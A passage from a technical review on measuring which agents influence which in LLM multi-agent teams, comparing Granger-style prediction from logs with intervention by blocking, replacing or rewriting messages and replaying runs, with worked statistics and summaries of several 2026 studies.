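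In 148 runs with 19 types of error, 27 of the 342 possible edges passed. In a second set of 393 runs with 13 types of error, 43 of 156 passed. Hou and colleagues then removed edges that didn't improve a model's fit enough to justify the extra coefficients, which left 13 edges in the first set and 23 in the second. They tested these by correcting the first error and rerunning the rest of the run, so there is more evidence that their edges are causal than there is for the edges of a purely predictive graph.

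Hou and colleagues also checked whether the graph helps a language model detect errors. For this test, they added back some of the stronger edges that had passed only the first stage. The resulting graph gave better results than a random graph on four of five open-weight models. They also rebuilt the graph from 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. Detection improved in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 12.4 points on a score that combines precision and recall.

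The random graph is a useful control because a language model might do better just from being prompted to look for related errors. An operator could use the same control for a graph of agents and add a version with every edge reversed. If the reversed graph helped as much as the original, the benefit would not depend on the direction of the edges.

### Recovering who communicates with whom

Exposure graphs are easier to check than influence graphs, because the system's design determines most of the correct graph. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for recovering communication structure from logs that don't state it. The method replaces agents' names with neutral labels and asks a language model to list up to 24 relations, such as one agent controlling another or reading from a shared store. The model must cite a passage for each relation,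 and fixed rules check the citations. The method then classifies the team as one of four structures: layers, a central coordinator, equal peers or a shared message pool.

The method chose the right structure for 798 of 851 logs (93.8%). However, those logs came from three frameworks that each used only one structure, so recognising the framework would have been enough to identify the structure. Liu and colleagues therefore ran all four structures in a single framework, with the same log format and the same kind of agent names. Accuracy fell to 76.5%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The shared message pool was the hardest to recognise, at 56.9%, perhaps because agents can read from a pool without addressing anyone.

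A small language model also classified failures better when given the structure. Its average score across 14 types of failure, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.173 to 0.350 with the true structure and to 0.346 with the recovered one.

These tests scored the type of structure, not the individual edges. Suppose a planner exchanges messages with a tester and two other agents, and those three never contact one another. This gives six directed edges. A method that wrongly put the tester at the centre would still get the type of structure right, but only two of its six edges would be correct.

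## Checking edges by intervention

The operator of an AI team can often test whether one agent influences another by blocking a message between them and rerunning the team from that point. Economists can't do this with the 2008 financial crisis, and neuroscientists can't return a brain to the exact state it was in a minute ago. If the system saves each agent's context, the files and any undelivered messages, the operator can restore the moment before the planner's message reaches the coder, then continue once with the message and once without it. Replaying the same bug reports in both runs rules them out as the cause of any difference. Blocking one message tests a single edge, whereas Riedl's randomised prompts changed a whole group at once.

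### Measuring the effect of an edge

The operator first picks a measure of the receiver's behaviour, such as whether the coder's next action is to edit the parser, one part of the program. The effect of one message is then

P(edit | message delivered) − P(edit | message blocked),

where both probabilities refer to runs that continue from the same saved state. For a count, such as lines changed, averages replace the probabilities. The effect of the edge from planner to coder is the average over many of the planner's messages. Measuring only the coder's next action, before other agents can respond to the change, keeps indirect paths out of the result.

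Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the operator changes nothing. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing a social deduction game, saves the state at the start of each day in 30 games, then replays the day with one player's speeches rewritten. It also replays each day with nothing rewritten to measure how much the runs vary on their own, because the model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Both kinds of replay reuse the stored responses from before the first rewritten speech, which removes some of the noise.

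Suppose the operator of the software team runs each condition 20 times:

| Planner's message | Coder edits the parser | Coder does something else | Share that edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Blocked | 6 | 14 | 30% |

The estimated effect is 40 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 14.5 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 12 to 68 points. The message very probably has an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

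If the true probabilities are 70% and 30%, an operator who runs each condition once would see no difference 42% of the time and a difference in the wrong direction 9% of the time. With five runs per condition, if the message had no effect and the coder edited the parser half the time anyway, the two counts would still differ by two or more in 34% of experiments. Detecting a smaller effect, from 40% to 60%, with 80% power takes about 95 runs per condition.

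Twenty reruns from one saved state measure the effect of only one message. To learn about the edge in general, the operator should spread the reruns over many tasks and treat each task as one observation. Usman and Williamson (2026) follow this principle in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, which uses a simulated social network. Their main experiment produced 35,616 posts, but posts within a run depend on one another, so they analysed them as 112 matched blocks, each with a single model, topic and random seed.

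An average over tasks can also hide influence. If the planner tells the coder to edit the parser in half of the tasks and to leave it alone in the other half, the average effect on editing may be zero even if the coder always obeys. Measuring whether the coder follows the planner's instructions avoids this problem.

### Choosing a replacement

Blocking a message can cause behaviour that would never occur in normal operation. A coder that expects instructions may wait, ask for them again or invent a plan, and the experiment then measures its reaction to the missing instructions. Replacing the message can be more informative. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays single decisions while changing only the text that an agent receives and its apparent author. The table adapts three of the paper's conditions to the software team and adds a delay.

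| What the coder receives instead | What the comparison with the original message tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole effect of getting the message |
| A fixed dummy text under the planner's name | The content, with the sender and format unchanged |
| The same text, shown as the coder's own earlier message | Whether it matters that the text came from the planner |
| The same text, three steps later | Whether the coder's response moves with the message |

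A dummy text can also seem odd, especially if it is unrelated to the task. A message the planner wrote at the same stage of another run is often a more natural replacement.

### E2-Explainer: removing one edge at a time

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, blocked edges to find out which ones a team needs. Their system, E2-Explainer, starts with a communication graph that another program has designed for a particular question. It scores each edge as follows:

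1. Run the team five times with every edge in place.
2. Run it five times with that edge's message blocked and everything else unchanged.
3. Subtract the average task score without the edge from the average with it. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
4. Combine this with a smaller term for how much more varied the final answers become when the edge is blocked. The two terms have weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

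A graph with ten edges therefore takes 100 runs per question. The researchers did this for 40 questions from each of six reasoning and coding benchmarks. They then trained a small neural network on the results to predict which edges and agents to keep in new graphs, so later questions need no blocking experiments.

In the main test, the network removed about 25% of the edges and 20% of the agents from graphs that four methods had produced. Token use fell by 20% to 26%, and average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. The reduction in token use is convincing because it occurred in all 24 combinations of method and benchmark. The accuracy gains are small. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a gain of 1.1 points amounts to fewer than two additional correct answers out of 153.

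When the researchers left out the differences in task score and retrained the network, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 75.8% on MMLU and from 90.7% to 86.9% on a coding benchmark. This is a better sign that the blocking experiments captured something real. In another test, they removed 75% of the edges but kept all the agents. Average accuracy still rose by 0.5 points, so many of the edges made little difference to the answers. Token use fell by only 5%, which suggests that most of the saving in the main test came from removing agents.

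E2-Explainer's scores measure an edge's value to the team, so they don't amount to an influence graph. If the planner's message makes the coder write a different but equally correct patch, the edge has influence but a task score of zero. A harmful edge also gets zero. Chance can raise the score of an edge that does nothing, because the method sets negative differences to zero and keeps positive ones. With five runs per condition, such an edge would have an average task score of about 0.12 on a question the team answers correctly half the time.

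One of the published examples shows how easily single runs can mislead. The question gives the number of files and apps on a phone before and after some deletions, and asks how many apps were deleted. The original team of agents answered 47. After E2-Explainer removed one agent, the team correctly answered 3. But another agent also changed its answer from 47 to 3, and the removal can't have caused that change because this agent had read only the question in both runs. Li and colleagues say the runs were independent, so they don't credit the removal with the correction.

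The E2-Explainer paper calls its method "Granger-style" by analogy. The method looks for an edge that improves the team's result, rather than a series that improves a prediction. It does this by blocking a message and running the team again, whereas a Granger test uses a log in which nobody changed anything. In the software team, a Granger test finds a strong edge from tester to reviewer, but blocking the tester's output would leave the reviewer's comment count unchanged. E2-Explainer's results are therefore not evidence that Granger tests on passive logs find the right edges.

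### CAIR: changing what an agent says

*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) ranks whole agents by their influence on a team's final output. The method first runs the team once on a typical request. Then, for each agent in turn, a language model rewrites that agent's output to be as different as possible while remaining a valid response, and the rest of the team continues from the rewritten output.

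CAIR measures how much the final output changes, using the distance between text embeddings. A bigger rewrite should cause a bigger change, so CAIR subtracts the size of the rewrite multiplied by the share of agent calls that the rewrite could affect. Suppose a rewrite changes the output of the second of four calls by 0.4 and the final output by 0.5. The rewrite could affect three of the four calls, so the adjusted change is 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.2. CAIR combines this with a measure of how much the sequence of agents changed, since a rewritten output can also change which agent acts next. For a new request, CAIR reuses the ranking from the most similar request it has already analysed.

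The researchers tested CAIR on 30 generated teams with 230 different functions. They had no true ranking of the agents' influence, so for each function they recorded 150 ordinary runs, trained a model to predict the final output from each agent's contribution, and ranked the agents by their importance to that prediction. CAIR agreed with this substitute ranking on the most influential agent for 76% of requests and on the complete order for 29%. In teams where each agent passes work to the next, it agreed on the most influential agent for only 35% of requests.

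This comparison uses a predictive ranking from passive logs as the truth and judges an intervention against it. An operator who wants to know whether predictions reveal influence needs to judge the predictions against the intervention instead. CAIR's intervention-based ranking did better in a practical test. Checking every agent's output for toxic language is slow, so the researchers checked only the top-ranked half of the agents. With CAIR's ranking, this cut delays by 28% and made the checks 5% less effective. The predictive ranking cut delays by about as much but made the checks 11% less effective.

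CAIR's cost formula counts one rerun for each rewritten output and none with the output unchanged, so some of the measured influence may be ordinary variation between runs. Rewriting an agent's output also changes what every later reader sees, so the score combines the effects of all of that agent's outgoing edges.

### What agents see and what moves them

An agent can receive many messages and respond to few of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, build this into a model with separate graphs for exposure and "realized influence". Each source gets a score, s, equal to the reader's exposure to it multiplied by the source's standing in the network. The source's share of influence on that reader is

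s^(1/β) / (the sum of the same expression over all the reader's sources),

where β is the width of the reader's attention. For three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a width of 1 gives shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. A width of 0.3 gives about 81%, 15% and 4%.

In one experiment, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem, with a confident but mistaken agent in the most central position. The group's accuracy was 64 percentage points higher with wide attention than with narrow attention. In a 16-agent social deduction game, the difference was 61 points. Removing the mistaken agent eliminated the collapse under narrow attention, which is good evidence that this agent caused it.

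However, the experiment sets the width instead of measuring it. The system shows each agent only the smallest group of peers that together account for 90% of its influence shares. At a width of 0.1, the reader in the example above would see only the first source. The large swings in accuracy therefore show the effect of showing agents fewer peers, not that agents ignore much of what they see. In a separate test where agents estimated a number, the model's weights predicted the group's average estimate fairly well (R² = 0.74). That supports the model as a description of the group but doesn't verify individual edges.

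Usman and Williamson measured the effect of exposure more directly. They put 12 agents on a simulated platform for six rounds and ran 448 trials with seven models. In one comparison, agents saw either no posts by their peers or five popular ones per round. Seeing the posts made the agents' final wording slightly but reliably more similar. It also reduced the share of agents who kept a minority view by 3.9 points in the main group of models, but had no clear effect on that share in a group of larger models.

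Another comparison isolated the effect of the number of accounts by showing every agent exactly one hostile post per round, from either a single account or one of four accounts. Using four accounts had no reliable advantage. On a stance scale from −3 to 3, the difference was +0.06 in the main group (95% range −0.01 to 0.13) and −0.04 in the larger models (−0.11 to 0.04). Four accounts would therefore add edges to an exposure graph without necessarily adding influence.

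### Do some agents consistently lead?

In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) looked for persistent leaders in 2,560 simulations. In each, 48 agents judged whether a medical statement was correct, then revised their answers over ten rounds after reading a summary of their neighbours' views. To measure an agent's outgoing influence, the researchers calculated how far its neighbours moved in the same direction one round after it changed its mind. They then subtracted how far randomly chosen agents moved, to remove shifts that affect the whole population.

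Savcisens and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in influence came from some agents being consistently more influential than others across statements. When all agents used the same model, the share was low. When some used models specialised in fields such as medicine or chemistry, it was 5.75% with randomly assigned roles and 2.95% with roles that matched the specialisms. They describe these differences as tendencies towards opinion leadership, not a fixed hierarchy.

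Influence in a single run is noisy, so a small share doesn't rule out finding leaders by averaging over many runs. If the remaining variation were independent from run to run, persistent differences that account for 5.75% of the variation in single runs would account for about 55% of it in 20-run averages. An operator should therefore not name a leader from one run, especially in a team that uses a single model. The measure is also observational, since the researchers didn't block any particular agent's messages. In a tightly connected network, what looks like influence between an agent and its neighbours may come from all of them following the same third agent.

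### Limits of intervention

The most obvious limit is the amount of computation required. Testing all 2,450 ordered pairs in a team of fifty, with 20 runs for each of two conditions, takes 98,000 runs. Testing only 250 possible edges still takes 10,000. Long runs add to the computation because each change requires rerunning everything after it. Giloni and colleagues report that CAIR needs J(J + 1)/2 calls for a run with J agent calls. They estimate that 15 requests with 70 calls each would take about a week.

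Randomising many messages in the same run takes fewer runs. Suppose the system blocks each message independently with a probability of 20%, and the planner sends the coder two messages per run. After 100 runs, the operator has about 40 blocked and 160 delivered messages on that edge, and similar numbers for every other edge with as much traffic. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the difference between blocked and delivered messages has a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points, if the messages count as independent observations. However, a team missing a fifth of its messages may not behave normally.

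Redundancy can hide influence. If the planner and an assistant both tell the coder to fix the parser, blocking only one message may not change what the coder does, even though blocking both would. E2-Explainer doesn't test combinations, and with 250 edges there would be 31,125 pairs to test. In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that combinations matter in teams that write software. They introduced errors into intermediate outputs, such as the plan or the choice of programming language. In 78.8% of cases, changing the programming language affected the correctness of the final code only when they also changed something else.

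The operator also has to decide what to keep fixed. When Hou and colleagues corrected one error and reran the steps after it, they kept every tool's original output. This isolates the effect on the agents' reasoning but misses effects that pass through tools. For example, if a blocked message leads the coder to write a faulty patch, the replayed test results will still come from the original patch.

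Replay is even harder in live systems with outside users, because an operator can't recall an email or put a customer back in the same situation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays conversations by changing one of a model's earlier replies and reusing the user's recorded messages. The user wrote those messages in response to the original reply, so they may not make sense after the changed one. Randomly delaying or withholding messages doesn't require replay, but it is suitable only where a missing message can't do serious harm.

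### Testing the predictive graph directly

None of the studies above compares the edges of a pairwise Granger graph with the results of interventions in the same team. Hou and colleagues come closest, but their graph links types of error, and testing only its candidate edges can't reveal how many real ones it missed. A direct test for agents would have five steps:

1. Choose a team that can be replayed, with fixed model versions, tools in an isolated environment and no outside users.
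2. Record a set of ordinary runs. Choose the measures, lags and threshold in advance, then build the pairwise graph.
3. In new runs of the same team, randomly deliver or replace messages on every possible edge, whether or not the pairwise graph contains it. Measure the same behaviour that the time series recorded.
4. Set a minimum effect, such as 10 percentage points. Count an edge as real if its whole uncertainty range lies above the minimum and as absent if the range lies entirely below it. Collect more runs for the rest.
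5. Compute precision and recall.

If messages can either encourage or discourage a behaviour, step 4 should use the absolute size of the effect. The minimum effect size matters because, with enough runs, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant.

Suppose a team of eight agents has 24 possible edges. Interventions show that 12 are real, and the pairwise graph contains 15, of which nine are real. Precision is 60% and recall is 75%. With only 15 edges in the graph, the 95% range for precision is about 36% to 80%, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison on several teams with different structures.

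Errors in the interventions also affect the score. If the interventions detect only 80% of the real edges, and the experimenter counts the rest as absent, a perfect predictive graph would appear to have a precision of 80%. The experimenter can check for such errors by including cases with a known answer. For example, two agents could receive the same broadcast at different times but have no way to reach each other. A pairwise test will probably link them, but the correct graph has no edge between them.

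The experimenter could use the same interventions to score other graphs, such as one from conditional tests, one from CASPIAN and one that links the agents who exchange the most messages. If the message-count graph scores as well as the Granger graph, the Granger test is no improvement over counting messages. Because pairwise tests also pick up indirect paths, the experimenter should score them a second time against total effects, by changing everything that one agent sends and observing the other agent several steps later.

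### Using the predictive graph as a shortlist

Even a graph with many false edges could reduce the number of runs needed by suggesting which edges to test first. In the earlier team of fifty with 250 possible edges, the uncorrected tests flag about 88, of which 80 are real. Testing only those 88 by intervention takes about 3,500 runs, compared with 10,000 for all 250. These figures assume that false edges arise only by chance. Common causes would add more, but the interventions would then expose them.

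In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) provide some evidence that logs can produce a useful shortlist. They removed events such as messages and tool calls from recorded runs and replayed the rest to see which removals had large effects. They then trained a model to predict those events from 13 features of the log, such as an event's position in the message network. On kinds of runs absent from its training data, the model's top five predictions included 93% of the most important events on average, compared with 73% for a simpler formula using the same features and about 45% for random selection.

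The high score for random choice suggests that many runs had few events to choose from. Cha and colleagues also used replays with no randomness, and most of the runs were adapted from question-answering and coding data sets, not recorded from working teams. Their model learned from the results of earlier replays, which a Granger test doesn't use. An operator could similarly test some edges first, then use the results to learn which log features, including the Granger p-value, best predict a real effect.

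A shortlist may miss redundant, cancelling and joint influences, so the operator should also test a random sample of the edges it leaves out. In the team of fifty, the shortlist omits about 162 possible edges. If the operator tests 40 of these and finds five real effects, about 20 of the 162 are probably real.
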